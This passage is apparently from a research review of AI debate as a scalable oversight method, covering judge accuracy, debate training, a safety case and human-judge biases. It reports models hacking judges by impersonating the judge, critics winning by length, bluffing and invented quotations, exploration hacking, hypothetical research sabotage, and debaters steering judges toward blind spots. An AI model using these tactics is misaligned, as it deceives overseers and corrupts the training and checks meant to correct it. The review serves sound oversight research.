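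In debates about common misconceptions, more capable judges made fewer mistakes, while the debaters' ability made little difference. The second finding is reassuring for anyone worried about stronger debaters. But the researchers also estimated that debate would succeed 51.7% of the time, barely better than guessing, when a weak judge oversees a model 400 points above it. This estimate allowed for intermediate steps in which each trusted model helps to oversee a slightly stronger one.

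The corresponding estimates for three other oversight games, including finding a hidden flaw in a program and identifying the secret killer in the party game Mafia, were between 9% and 14%. Random players almost never win these three games, so debate's much higher estimate is weak evidence that debate is the best method. All the estimates fell as the gap grew, and debate's approached 50%.

These are projections from fitted lines, and Engels and colleagues assume that the lines continue and that the steps don't affect one another. Chatbot Arena also partly measures which style people like. The 51.7% figure is too uncertain to use as a forecast, but the pattern agrees with the other experiments. Kenton and colleagues saw no benefit for their weakest judge or for the one that matched the debaters, and Elasky and colleagues saw none for their 4-billion-parameter Qwen judge. Any benefit they found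 went to judges between those extremes.

### Settling the dispute before it reaches the judge

If a weak judge can't follow a debate, the rules may need to change. In 2019, OpenAI's researchers moved away from free-form debate after dishonest debaters kept changing the subject. *Investigating the limits of free-form debate as a scalable oversight strategy* (Tan, Tsyplenkov and colleagues, 2026) returns to that format. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) replaces the contest between debaters with an attempt to reach agreement.

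In this method, two models answer a question independently. If they disagree, each reads the other's argument and looks for the crux, the premise or step the disagreement depends on. Each then reconsiders how confident it is and either keeps its answer or adopts the other one. They stop when they agree or after five turns, and the judge reads the exchange.

Suppose two models calculate how long a satellite takes to orbit the Earth and get different times. Their debate reveals that one used the satellite's height above the ground and the other its distance from the Earth's centre. The crux is which distance the formula requires. It requires the distance from the centre, so the first model should change its answer, and the judge doesn't have to compare two pages of calculations.

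Jiang and colleagues tested this on 620 expert-level multiple-choice questions on which the two models disagreed and exactly one was right. Two weak models served as judges. The table averages over both judges and three collections of questions:

| Models consulted | Judge alone | Two independent consultants | Debate | Disagreement resolution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 | 19.2% | 59.3% | 52.2% | 56.5% |
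| GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking | 19.9% | 54.6% | 46.3% | 67.6% |
| Average | 19.6% | 57.0% | 49.2% | 62.1% |

Disagreement resolution beat debate by an average of 12.9 percentage points, with a gap of 4.3 points for the first pair of models and 21.3 for the second. Debate's accuracy of 49.2% is about what a judge would get by guessing between the two answers. It was also lower than when the judge saw two independent cases, so the arguing lowered these judges' accuracy.

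The judge contributed little to the improvement. The two models ended up agreeing in at least 96% of cases, and one of the judges, GPT-4o-mini, adopted the agreed answer in 605 of 607. Accuracy therefore depends almost entirely on whether the models agree on the right answer. Always choosing the answer of the better model in each pair would have been right 64.6% of the time, slightly more often than disagreement resolution. A judge wouldn't necessarily know which model was better, but the comparison shows that the method added little to the better model's own answers.

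Sometimes the model with the right answer gave in to the other, which Jiang and colleagues call an agreement trap. On the hardest questions, from Humanity's Last Exam, judges using the first pair of models were right about 38% of the time after disagreement resolution and about 57% after reading two independent cases. With the same pair, disagreement resolution beat debate by 6.3 points for the weakest judges but trailed it by about 3 points for stronger ones, who could apparently learn something from the conflict between the models.

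All of this assumes that both models are trying to find the truth. Jiang and colleagues say that a dishonest model would undermine debate as much as disagreement resolution. But in a debate, the honest side can't concede, so the judge always sees an objection. In disagreement resolution, a dishonest model could hold its position until the honest one gave in, and a judge who nearly always accepts the consensus would then accept the lie.

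## Training a model by debate

In most of these experiments, fooling the judge about one question did not make a debater more likely to fool it about the next. The 2018 proposal, however, was to train debaters with verdicts as rewards, so each verdict makes the winning kind of answer a little more likely. If one answer in a hundred exploits a weakness in the judge at first, nearly all of them can do so after thousands of verdicts.

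Suppose a judge accepts 90% of wrong solutions that contain the phrase "as any expert can verify" and 20% of other wrong solutions. If one wrong solution in a hundred contains the phrase, the judge accepts 20.7% of wrong solutions overall, and nobody would notice a problem. But solutions with the phrase earn more reward, so training makes them more common, until the judge accepts close to 90% of wrong solutions. Researchers call it reward hacking when a model earns a high training reward by exploiting errors in the reward instead of doing the task, and judge hacking when the errors are a judge's. Random mistakes do much less harm, because right solutions still earn more than wrong ones on average.

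Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained two small language models on school mathematics problems against fixed judges, with no opponent. The judges saw each solution but not the correct answer. One judge accepted 57% of the smaller model's answers at first and 91% after training, while the share that were correct fell from 33% to 25%. Another judge ended up accepting nearly every answer, though only 2% were correct. When Wang rewarded correct answers instead, the same model's accuracy hardly changed, so the fall came from training against the judges. The errors could be very simple. A much larger judge accepted a solution by the larger model in which every step was right until the last, which added 5, 8 and 28 to get 31.

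### A solver, a critic and a fixed judge

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (reinforcement learning from AI feedback), Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind tested whether an opponent can prevent this. They trained one language model, similar to Gemini 2.5 Flash, in two roles. The solver wrote a solution to a competition mathematics problem, and the critic read the solution and critiqued it. In both roles, the model could reason privately before writing.

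The judge was a smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which read both texts and decided whether the solver's final answer was correct. It did not change during training. This imitates a company using an older model to train its successor. The judge could solve 66.7% of the test problems itself. The solver started slightly below that level but soon exceeded it.

The judge voted eight times on each exchange, and each side's reward was its share of the votes. If the solver won six votes, it received 0.75 and the critic 0.25. If a better critique of the same solution took four of those six votes from the solver, the rewards would be reversed. To train the critic, the researchers sampled several critiques of one solution and compared their rewards. They trained the solver in the same way, with several solutions to one problem.

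For comparison, the researchers also trained the model in two other ways. In one, it was a solver with the same judge but no critic. In the other, they rewarded it for matching the correct answers. In the debate and solver-only versions, they used the correct answers only to measure progress.

Brown-Cohen and Kenton explain in a post with the same title as the paper that, as in the 2018 proposal, only the solver's first answer matters after training. The main test is therefore whether the model solves more problems. The judge's accuracy matters because it determines what the model learns.

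### Rising rewards and falling accuracy

To detect hacking, Kenton and colleagues measured how closely the judge's verdicts followed the ground truth. If the judge accepts $a$ right solutions and $b$ wrong ones, and rejects $c$ right ones and $d$ wrong ones, the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) is

$$\text{MCC}=\frac{ad-bc}{\sqrt{(a+b)(a+c)(d+b)(d+c)}}.$$

It is 1 if the judge is always right and about 0 if its verdicts have no relation to the truth. The researchers treated a falling MCC as the sign of reward hacking. An invented example with 100 solutions shows why:

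| | Right solutions accepted | Wrong solutions accepted | Solver's average reward | Judge accuracy | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 70 of 75 | 5 of 25 | 0.75 | 90% | 0.73 |
| Later | 74 of 75 | 20 of 25 | 0.94 | 79% | 0.34 |

The solver's reward has risen by a quarter, although it solves no more problems than before. The MCC would also fall if a critic persuaded the judge to reject correct solutions.

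Without a critic, the solver's reward kept rising while the MCC fell. The solver's accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then declined. The solver had learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge or a critic, and about 90% of its solutions contained them by the time training was 30% complete. It also declared problems flawed. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

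With a critic, the MCC held steady for much longer. Accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed near that level. The model trained on the correct answers reached 77.3%, so debate recovered

$$\frac{74.7-72.6}{77.3-72.6}\approx45\%$$

of the gap between training with the judge alone and training with the correct answers.

That percentage makes a gain of about two points sound larger than it is. It is also imprecise, because the researchers trained only one model with the correct answers. If that model's true peak were 75.9%, the lower end of its 95% interval, debate would have recovered about 65% of the gap.

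The stability is more useful than the higher peak. Developers who had the correct answers could stop ordinary training at its best point and lose only two points. Without those answers, they wouldn't know when to stop, and the model would get worse as its reward rose. However, the researchers used a quarter of the usual learning rate in the debate runs, so each step changed the model less, and only half of each batch trained the solver. Slower learning alone might have delayed some of the hacking.

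Two simpler remedies failed. Asking the judge to choose the better of two solutions led to faster hacking, and making the solver write in short numbered steps lowered its peak accuracy.

Another experiment suggests why hacking spreads so easily. When the researchers trained on only a fifth of the problems, the model rewarded for correct answers did noticeably worse on new problems. The gap between old and new problems widened much less for the model rewarded by the judge. Kenton and colleagues suggest that a judge makes similar mistakes on many kinds of questions, while mathematical skills are more specific, so a trick that works on a few problems can earn a reward on many others.

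### Critics that won by length

The first debate runs failed because the critics exploited the judge's weaknesses. Their critiques grew longer, and they soon won on almost every problem. Model judges tend to favour longer text, and the critic also has an advantage because it replies to a finished solution, while the solver has to prepare for any possible attack. If the judge rejects every solution, the solver gets no reward whether it is right or wrong, so training no longer favours correct solutions. According to Brown-Cohen and Kenton, accuracy collapsed in these runs.

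Kenton and colleagues fixed this by limiting critiques to 50, 100 or 150 words and deducting reward for any excess. They did not limit the critic's private reasoning. All three limits gave similar accuracy, though at 150 words the critic became more aggressive and sometimes dominated. However, a subtle error may take more than 150 words to explain. The researchers think that debate training leads to judge hacking by default unless developers restrict the players.

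The limits did not make critics honest. In most runs, the researchers told the critic to be an "honest broker" and to confirm correct solutions. It often conceded early in training but rarely by the end. It behaved just like a critic told to present the strongest evidence against every solution. Some of its objections were to steps the solver had skipped. Others were quibbles, such as whether a problem meant real or complex numbers.

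Elasky and colleagues found that debate helps only when the critic is better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones. Training the critic to win doesn't reward it for using that ability honestly. In a separate test, Kenton and colleagues rewarded the critic for classifying solutions correctly, and it learned fairly well. When they rewarded it for bringing the judge to the correct verdict, it improved only slowly, which suggests that convincing this judge was harder than recognizing whether a solution was right.

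Brown-Cohen and Kenton accept a dishonest critic. They compare it to a defence attorney who makes the strongest possible argument whether or not the client is guilty, and the critic may even lie as long as the solver's answers improve. This can work if false objections succeed less often than true ones. Suppose the judge accepts 40% of right solutions and 10% of wrong ones after hearing the critic. Right solutions are still accepted four times as often as wrong ones, so the solver learns to be right. But the critic may keep getting better at deception until the judge accepts right solutions no more often than wrong ones.

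### Weaker judges and an extra round

Kenton and colleagues then weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its written assessment to 50 words, so that it could no longer solve many of the problems itself. Without a critic, the solver very quickly learned to exploit this judge. Adding a critic helped, and letting the solver answer the critique, which had made no difference with the normal judge, helped further. With this rebuttal, the solver became almost as accurate as it had been with the normal judge and no rebuttal.

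Elasky and colleagues had also found no benefit from rebuttals, but their critics were mostly honest. Here, the critics facing the weakened judge bluffed, invented quotations and wrote in capitals, which gave the solver something to correct. The solver's rebuttals used capitals too and accused the critic, but the judge went back to examining the mathematics.

In another test, the researchers told the solver to give wrong answers. At first it did, and sometimes revealed the instruction with remarks such as "Wait, I was supposed to give a wrong answer". Training overrode the instruction, and accuracy reached about the same peak as before, with or without a critic. This is a mild test, because an instruction in a prompt is much easier to train away than a learned goal that a model conceals.

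Kenton and colleagues say that reward hacking gets worse when the judge is weaker than the model it judges. Wang asked whether that gap matters, or only how good the judge is. One judge was about six times the size of the model it judged, and another about five times. The first judge's model fooled it to the same degree 3.5 times sooner, whereas it should have taken at least as long if the gap were decisive. The second judge was better at telling right answers from wrong ones. However, with only 12 pairings of model and judge, Wang couldn't separate the two explanations statistically. Nearly all of the judges were also at least as large as the models they judged.

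### Why another team's critics learned spurious objections

Wells and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment at about the same time and saw judge hacking get worse. They trained the language model Qwen3-30B as both solver and critic on competition mathematics, with the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B as judge. The solver's accuracy rose more than it did without a critic. But the critic learned to condemn every solution in harsh, emotive language, and the judge rejected more and more correct solutions. In a longer version, the critic first wrote that the solution appeared correct, then attacked it in the final turn, when the solver could no longer reply.

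Kenton and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to the task. Qwen could already solve most of the problems, which they think led Wells and colleagues to restrict its reasoning artificially. If nearly every solution is right, a critic can seldom win with a genuine objection. This is plausible but can't be the whole explanation, because the critics in Kenton's own experiments also hacked the judge before the word limit, on problems that left plenty of room for improvement.

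Wells and colleagues blamed the rules instead. Their critic was rewarded only when the judge rejected a solution, and it had the last word. Kenton's main experiment used the same two rules and the judge's verdicts remained reliable, so these rules don't make hacking inevitable. But having the last word may matter more when the judge is weak, since the rebuttal helped Kenton's weakened judge.

The length limit and the strength of the judge have better support. Wells and colleagues allowed critiques several times longer than Kenton did, and in Kenton's experiment critics dominated when they could write at length. Weakening Kenton's judge led to more bluffing and less reliable verdicts. In Wells and colleagues' experiment, a judge as strong as the debaters lost reliability more slowly than the small judge. But nobody has changed these factors one at a time in both set-ups, and Wells and colleagues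 reported only one run of each version.

Both experiments show that debate can make the solver more accurate even while the critic behaves badly, but their results differ on whether the judge's verdicts stay reliable. Reliable verdicts matter most for tasks where nobody can measure the solver's accuracy.

### Whether the critic needs training

Training both sides is expensive, so in 2026 Gould and colleagues at the research group Arcadia Alignment tried a cheaper substitute. For each problem, a language model wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each critique. A weaker model read each exchange and estimated the chance that the solution was right. The researchers then calculated what would happen if the solver submitted the best-scoring of $n$ randomly drawn solutions and the critic used the most damaging of $m$ critiques. Raising $n$ imitates more training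 for the solver, and raising $m$ does the same for the critic.

If a solution's score ranks $r$th from the bottom out of $N$, the probability that the solver submits it is

$$\left(\frac{r}{N}\right)^n-\left(\frac{r-1}{N}\right)^n.$$

With 50 solutions and $n=10$, the judge's favourite has an 18% chance of being chosen, compared with 2% when the solver picks at random. If the judge's favourites are often wrong, accuracy falls as $n$ rises.

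This happened on programming problems when there was no critic, but adding one reversed the fall. Rebuttals helped further on programming problems and visual puzzles, but reduced accuracy on formal mathematical proofs. Choosing the most damaging critiques made almost no difference on average, so an ordinary critic with suitable instructions seemed to be enough.

One of the programming problems shows how a stronger critic can help a judge. A walker moves at random around a star-shaped network, starting from the centre, and the program must calculate the average number of steps needed to visit every point. The proposed formula was wrong. After a weak critique that found no counterexample, the judge gave the formula a 59% chance of being right. In a stronger critique, the critic tested a network with two arms of one point each, where the formula gives 6, and said that the true answer was 4.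 The judge's estimate fell to zero. The correct answer is 5, because the first step reaches one end and getting from there to the other takes four more steps on average. The critic had found a counterexample but miscalculated its answer, and the judge reached the right verdict without noticing the error.

The finding that critics need no training conflicts with Kenton's preliminary runs, in which critics that didn't learn alongside the solver gave no improvement over training without a critic. The results may differ because selection works on one problem at a time, so it can't produce a solver that has learned one trick for all of them, such as impersonating the judge. A fixed critic might never expose that trick. Arcadia Alignment acknowledges this limitation. Its main experiment also used only 28 problems, too few to rule out a small benefit from stronger critics.

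Earlier work also suggests that an opponent changes what a model learns. In 2024, Arnesen and colleagues trained a small model, Llama 3 8B, on debates against itself about stories that the judge couldn't read. At some points, the model wrote two alternative speeches, and training favoured whichever left the judge more confident in the model's side. The judge's accuracy rose by 4 percentage points as the debaters improved. When the researchers trained a consultant in a similar way, it became more convincing, but the judge's accuracy didn't improve.

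The trained debater quoted 96% more words than before training. The consultant quoted fewer, and 98% of what it quoted in its second speech repeated material from its first. The debaters that did best with the training judge also tended to do best with a different judge (a correlation of 0.98), but the correlation for consultants was only 0.51. The consultant had apparently learned what worked on the training judge. The debaters had to defend assigned answers, so the experiment tested whether training improved the judge's verdicts, not whether it made the model's own answers more accurate.

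### A safety case and its assumptions

Suppose a company wants to let a very capable model do AI research, but worries that it might sabotage the work by inventing results. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, set out how the company might argue that debate training had made this safe. A safety case lays out the reasons and evidence for believing that a system is safe in a particular setting. In this one, the model works in a sealed datacentre for perhaps 12 hours at a time and produces a research paper. The company then resets the datacentre. The argument depends on four claims:

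| Claim | What it requires | Evidence from training experiments |
|---|---|---|
| The model has learned to debate well | Training finds the best strategies, and the model doesn't avoid any of them | Progress levelled off, but nobody tested for deliberate avoidance |
| A model that debates well is mostly correct | Judges make no serious systematic errors, and the rules defeat obfuscated arguments | Critics exploited systematic errors |
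| Its error rate stays low in use | Training continues, with accurate rewards | Accuracy held up with a critic and fell without one |
| A few errors can't cause serious harm | Sabotage takes many bad actions | None |

On the first claim, Kenton and colleagues pitted solvers and critics from slightly different stages of training against each other. Early in training, later versions beat earlier ones. The critic stopped clearly improving after about a quarter of the training and the solver after about 40%, with no sign that the two were cycling through the same strategies. This is some evidence that training stabilised, but not that it found the best strategies.

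A model might also avoid trying a strategy so that training can't reinforce it, which researchers call exploration hacking. For example, a critic could never try a good counterargument, to keep people from learning about it. Buhl and colleagues say they don't yet know how to rule this out and call it a major gap. Kenton's solver stopped following an instruction to give wrong answers, but nobody had given it a reason to hide good strategies from training.

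The second claim faces the most direct challenge. The judge's random errors should average out over training, but a preference for long critiques doesn't. The researchers could address this preference with a word limit because they had found it, and they had correct answers that showed them accuracy was collapsing. The final solver still got about a quarter of the problems wrong. A model judged each exchange and the critiques were short, so the experiments provide no evidence about human judges or long obfuscated arguments.

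Buhl and colleagues planned to use prover-estimator debate, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues designed to defeat obfuscated arguments. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou trained language models with this protocol. They report that the incentives did not work as intended, even though they had carefully matched the rewards to the theory's assumptions.

The results are more encouraging for the third claim. The safety case relies on continued training to correct the model as its work changes. Continued training makes the model worse if it can hack the judge, as happened without a critic. With a critic, accuracy held up over many further steps, though the problems were all of one kind.

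The fourth claim depends on how the company uses the model. Suppose the model takes 1,000 actions in a run, each with a 0.1% chance of being bad, and sabotage requires ten bad actions. If the bad actions are independent, the chance of sabotage is about one in nine million. But a deliberately harmful model could concentrate its bad actions in a single run, and the calculation would no longer apply. Buhl and colleagues conclude that the whole argument is not strong with current techniques.

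## Human judges with prior beliefs and biases

The safety case by Buhl and colleagues assumes that judges make no serious systematic errors. Judge hacking in training showed that critics can quickly find such errors in a model judge. People make systematic errors too, and in *AI alignment is a human problem*, Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues list biased and context-sensitive judgement among five bottlenecks in human supervision of AI. The QuALITY experiments largely avoided this problem because nobody has an opinion about an obscure science fiction story before reading the arguments, whereas many people already have one about vaccines.

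### Believers and sceptics on COVID-19

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, surveyed 650 people in the United States and chose 68 as judges. Half held mainstream views about COVID-19, and half were sceptics who believed that the virus was man-made and that vaccines and masks didn't work. Each judge said whether a claim was true or false, read three rounds of argument from GPT-4o, commented on each round, and then answered again. The researchers compared debate with consultancy.

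One claim was that hydroxychloroquine consistently improves the prognosis of hospitalized patients, and another was that talking can leave droplets in the air for 8 to 14 minutes. The debaters could cite web pages that the judge couldn't read, including pages of misinformation. Reliable pages were much easier to find, so the debater with the true answer probably had better material, as in the QuALITY debates.

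On COVID-19 claims, debate raised human judges' accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while accuracy fell slightly with consultancy, from 61.4% to 60.0%. Rahman and colleagues report that debate beat consultancy by 4 to 10 percentage points across COVID-19 and climate claims. The 10-point lead was on COVID-19, so the lead on climate was apparently about 4 points.

On COVID-19, debate's lead over consultancy was 15.2 points among mainstream judges and 4.7 among sceptics. The two groups were about equally accurate after debates, but mainstream judges were less accurate than sceptics after consultancies. This difference in debate's lead could be due to chance ($p=0.13$).

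The comparison is also flawed because the researchers chose all 51 debate judges from the consultancy group, based on their thoughtful engagement and well-argued answers. These judges had therefore already practised the task, and they may have been people who would benefit more from any arguments. Some of the claims also don't test the beliefs that divided the groups. For example, a sceptic about masks has no particular reason to resist a claim that flight helped bats evolve protection against viruses.

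The debaters relied mostly on conflicting evidence and seldom tried to build rapport or tell stories. Two models detected conflicting evidence in about two thirds of the debates. This is reassuring about GPT-4o, but nobody had trained it to win these debates, and a model trained to win may argue differently.

Rahman and colleagues also gave GPT-4o the human judges' demographic details and COVID-19 beliefs and had it judge in their place. After debates in which the debaters knew whom they were addressing, these imitation judges were right 78.5% of the time, compared with 70.1% for the human judges. The two groups agreed on only 66% of verdicts, not much more than the roughly 61% expected at those accuracies if their errors were unrelated.

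### Correcting a false belief

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, arranged for about half of their judges to start with a false belief. They chose ten scientific and technological developments that few people know well, including supersonic aircraft. Someone who thinks such aircraft never existed will probably also think that American policy on them in the 1970s concerned only exploratory research. In fact, the policy restricted an existing market.

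Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 defended the two statements in three turns each, with up to 100 words per turn. The debaters had no hidden source to quote from, and each participant judged only one exchange. The experiment had 507 participants in five conditions, including these three:

| Condition | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| Debate, same question afterwards | 41.3% | 57.6% |
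| Debate, related question afterwards | 50.6% | 58.4% |
| Consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% |

In the first row, 38 of the 92 judges were right before the debate and 53 (57.6%) were right after it. The improvement is statistically significant ($p=0.028$), but the final accuracy isn't far above the 50% expected from guessing. With so few judges, its 95% confidence interval runs from about 47% to 67%, which includes 50%.

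The debate group's low starting accuracy also makes its gain look better. If a debate confused everyone until they answered at random, accuracy would rise from 41.3% to 50%, which is more than half of the reported gain. The consultancy group started at about 50%, so confusion couldn't have raised its accuracy. After the arguments, judges in debates were 9 percentage points more accurate than judges in consultancies, but a difference of that size could easily be chance in groups this small. Consultancy did make judges more confident without making them more accurate, which is a clear disadvantage.

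The second row shows results from a test of whether judges had changed their broader belief. After reading the debate about American policy, for example, these judges were asked whether an accident in 2000 involved a commercial flight or a test flight. Someone now convinced that supersonic airliners had existed should choose the commercial flight. Carro and colleagues conclude that the benefit transferred, because the final accuracies in the two debate conditions were almost the same. But the 58.4% accuracy wasn't significantly above chance ($p=1.0$ after correcting for the number of tests). The 95% interval for the difference between the two conditions runs from −15 to +13 points, so the benefit could have transferred fully or not at all.

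More confident judges were somewhat more likely to be right. Among people who had read a debate and answered the same question, 61.3% were right overall, compared with 75.0% of the most confident 28%. Confidence was a better guide to accuracy in the QuALITY debates run by Khan and colleagues, where judges could rely on verified quotations, than in Carro's, where judges had only the debaters' claims to go on.

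### Model judges that already knew the answers

Carro and colleagues gave the same debates to language models. These are the results for models that had no instructions about what to believe:

| Judge | Accuracy before debate | Accuracy after debate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
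| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Only the rise for GPT-5.2 ($p=0.044$) and the fall for Gemma, a very small model, were statistically significant. The fall for Claude Sonnet 4 was just short of significant ($p=0.068$), and a consultancy lowered that model's accuracy by about as much.

Claude Sonnet 4 was still 21 points more accurate than people after the debate that apparently lowered its accuracy, though the paper's title could suggest that people are the better judges here. The models had probably learned the relevant facts in training, so debate could do little to raise their accuracy and had more room to lower it. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it supplies information the judge lacks, which fits the contrast between the QuALITY experiments and the later ones without hidden text.

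To imitate people with false beliefs, the researchers also told some models what to believe about each topic. When assigned a false belief, Claude Sonnet 4 was right 13.1% of the time before the debate and 8.1% after it, while Gemini 2.5 Pro improved from 3.5% to 20.2%. These figures are hard to interpret because the researchers told the judges both to answer from the assigned perspective and to change their answer if the arguments were strong enough. A judge that kept its original answer may have been following the first instruction rather than misjudging the arguments.

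### Jargon, length and the innocent suspect

Judges bring prior beliefs to a debate. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, studied weaknesses that a debater can exploit in a judge with no stake in the answer. They used four detective stories with known culprits. One model accused the culprit, and another accused an innocent person whom many readers of the original story had suspected. The debaters could interpret the story's facts but were told not to invent any. The judge read six speeches but not the story.

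The researchers then rewrote one side's later speeches using one of four devices:

- Anchoring changes where information appears, so that an early point frames the rest.
- Jargon replaces plain words with technical or legal ones. An invented example is "exclusive custodial access" for "he had the only key".
- Fallacies include false dilemmas and misrepresentations of the opponent's argument.
- Verbosity makes the speeches longer.

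The true side used the device in half of the rewritten debates, and the false side used it in the other half. Four unaltered debates brought the total to 68. After exclusions, there were 369 judges, who each judged one debate and could earn a $0.50 bonus for naming the culprit.

On average, the devices moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points toward the side that used them ($p=0.002$, 95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). If judges would otherwise split evenly, the side with the device would win about 59% of the verdicts, whether or not it was right.

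| Device | Shift toward the side using it | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Verbosity | 11.1 points | −0.8 to 22.3 |
| Anchoring | 9.2 points | −2.4 to 20.4 |
| Jargon | 7.2 points | −3.9 to 17.8 |
| Fallacies | 7.1 points | −3.9 to 18.0 |

No single device had a significant effect, but the four estimates are similar and in the same direction, so the evidence supports an effect only for the devices as a group. The result for verbosity is also ambiguous because the longer speeches contained an extra supporting reason. Judges who found them more convincing might have been responding to that reason rather than to the length.

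Liu and colleagues also selected the debates for their effect on model judges. Six models judged each rewritten debate, and the researchers kept it only if at least one model moved toward the side with the device and none moved away. Otherwise they generated a new version. Unselected jargon might therefore move people less than 8.6 points. Debate training also favours whatever wins, so the result is a better guide to debates between models trained to win than to ordinary debates.

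A more serious limitation is that the opponent couldn't respond to the device. The researchers rewrote one side's speeches but left the other side's unchanged, so if a rewritten speech used a false dilemma, the opponent's rebuttal still addressed the original argument. In a real debate, the opponent could point out the third possibility. The experiment shows that judges don't discount these devices on their own, but it doesn't test whether an opponent can neutralize them, which is how debate is supposed to protect a judge.

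Warning judges about bias might help if they act on the warning. After giving their verdicts, 30% of participants correctly identified the biased side. These participants had chosen that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else. However, people who have just rejected an argument may be more willing to call it biased, so the verdicts may have influenced who identified the bias.

Speaking order was associated with an even larger difference. Judges were right 63% of the time when the true side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second, so the first speaker won about 60% of the verdicts in both cases. But there were only four stories, and each kept the same speaking order in every version, so the suspects accused first may have happened to look guiltier. The two figures average about 52%, barely better than guessing. Participants who explained their verdicts by physical evidence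 rather than by motive or opportunity were right 77% of the time, and the others 46%. Liu and colleagues suggest testing whether judges improve when the rules direct them to such evidence.

### Steering toward a blind spot

A bias that is small on average could do much more damage when debaters choose which question the judge must answer. In the talk *What Happens When They're Smarter Than Us?* (2026), Voudouris, a cognitive scientist at AISI, argues that debaters can steer arguments toward a judge's blind spots.

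Suppose a judge answers 98% of ordinary questions correctly but believes that a 20% cut followed by a 20% rise restores the original amount. A debater claims that a preschool's budget is the same as it was two years ago. His opponent knows that the budget was cut by 20% and then raised by 20%, which leaves it at 96% of its old level ($0.8\times1.2$). She challenges the false step, as the 2018 proposal says she should, and the dispute narrows until the judge only has to decide whether the cut and the rise cancel out. The judge confidently says they do, so the honest debater loses even though she found the error and made her opponent defend it.

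Asking the judge again wouldn't help, because she makes the same mistake every time.

AISI's *dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* states the problem more precisely. Suppose people are wrong on at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of questions drawn from some distribution $\mu$, but nobody knows which ones. If $\mu$ describes the questions people normally meet, a small $\varepsilon$ guarantees little, because trained debaters may bring judges a very different set of questions. In the example, $\varepsilon$ is 2%, but the judge could be wrong in every debate that ends with a question about successive percentages.

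The post proposes a rule to protect against such errors. Alice argues that a statement is true, and Bob tries to refute it. Bob may overrule the judge's answers on certain kinds of question, as long as these make up at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the distribution. If Alice is the one lying about the budget, Bob can overrule the judge on successive percentages. With unlimited computing power, Alice can win only if she has an argument that survives any set of errors of that size.

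This protection is a disadvantage when Alice is honest. If her argument depends on one step, a dishonest Bob can overrule the correct answer to that step. Prover-estimator debate also has trouble with arguments that fail if any part of them fails.

Bob's power also depends on the choice of distribution. A reader of the post considered a debate about whether a particular computer program ever stops running. Questions relevant to that program are a tiny fraction of the questions about all possible programs, so Bob could overrule every answer that bears on the dispute. Another reader asked how anyone would choose $\varepsilon$ for questions with no known answers. One suggestion in reply was to raise it until the system stopped making useful progress, then lower it a little. That method sets $\varepsilon$ by how much performance developers are willing to lose, and does not ensure that human errors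 stay below it.

### Whether a jury would help

Voudouris proposes a partial remedy he calls debate-by-jury, in which several people judge each debate. He says juries help when jurors' errors are relatively uncorrelated, but that combining their verdicts can amplify a bias they share.

A hypothetical jury of five illustrates both effects. Each juror is right 80% of the time on 90% of questions, but only 20% of the time on the other 10%, where they share a blind spot. Their errors are otherwise independent. On questions chosen at random, a single juror is right 74% of the time and the majority is right 85% of the time. But if a debater knows about the blind spot and can steer the dispute to a question within it, the majority is right only 6% of the time, compared with 20% for a single juror.

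Replacing some jurors with people who lack the blind spot improves the result on that question:

| Jurors with the blind spot | Chance that the majority is right |
|---|---|
| 5 of 5 | 6% |
| 3 of 5 | 35% |
| 2 of 5 | 65% |
| 0 of 5 | 94% |

The devices that Liu and colleagues tested may be hard to counter in this way, because most people are probably swayed by them to some degree. If a device raises each juror's chance of choosing a side from 50% to 58.6%, the majority of a five-person jury will choose that side about 66% of the time.

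Carro and colleagues tested panels of people and models. In the first two rows of this table, the percentages are for group decisions. In the other two, they are for the individual people:

| Panel | Before debate | After debate | After discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, majority vote | 43.1% | 62.5% | No discussion |
| People, votes weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% | No discussion |
| People who discussed the debate together | 52.0% | 63.0% | 62.2% |
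| One person with two models | 50.5% | 54.3% | 57.1% |

Both kinds of voting brought significant improvements ($p=0.028$), and weighted voting gave the highest accuracy of any human condition. Discussion made almost no difference.

Most of the nearly 20-point gain for weighted voting came from the debate rather than from combining votes. The researchers combined the answers of people from the debate and discussion conditions instead of recruiting separate voting panels. After the debate, those people were individually right about 61% of the time. Weighting their votes added about 4 points, and an ordinary majority vote added only about 1. Before the debate, when individuals were right about 47% of the time, both kinds of voting were slightly less accurate than individuals. This is what we would expect from Voudouris's argument, but the percentages come from only 72 groups, too few to measure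 such small differences well.

The best evidence that diversity helps judges comes from panels of models. Carro and colleagues gave each model a true or false belief, so that a panel contained both. When seven judges drawn at random from five different models discussed a debate, their accuracy rose from 58.3% to 64.3% ($p=0.006$). When seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4 discussed a debate, their accuracy fell from 50.9% to 48.1%, which could be chance. But the diverse panels also had varied demographic personas, so the benefit could come from the personas, the different models or both. The researchers didn't test voting in diverse panels.

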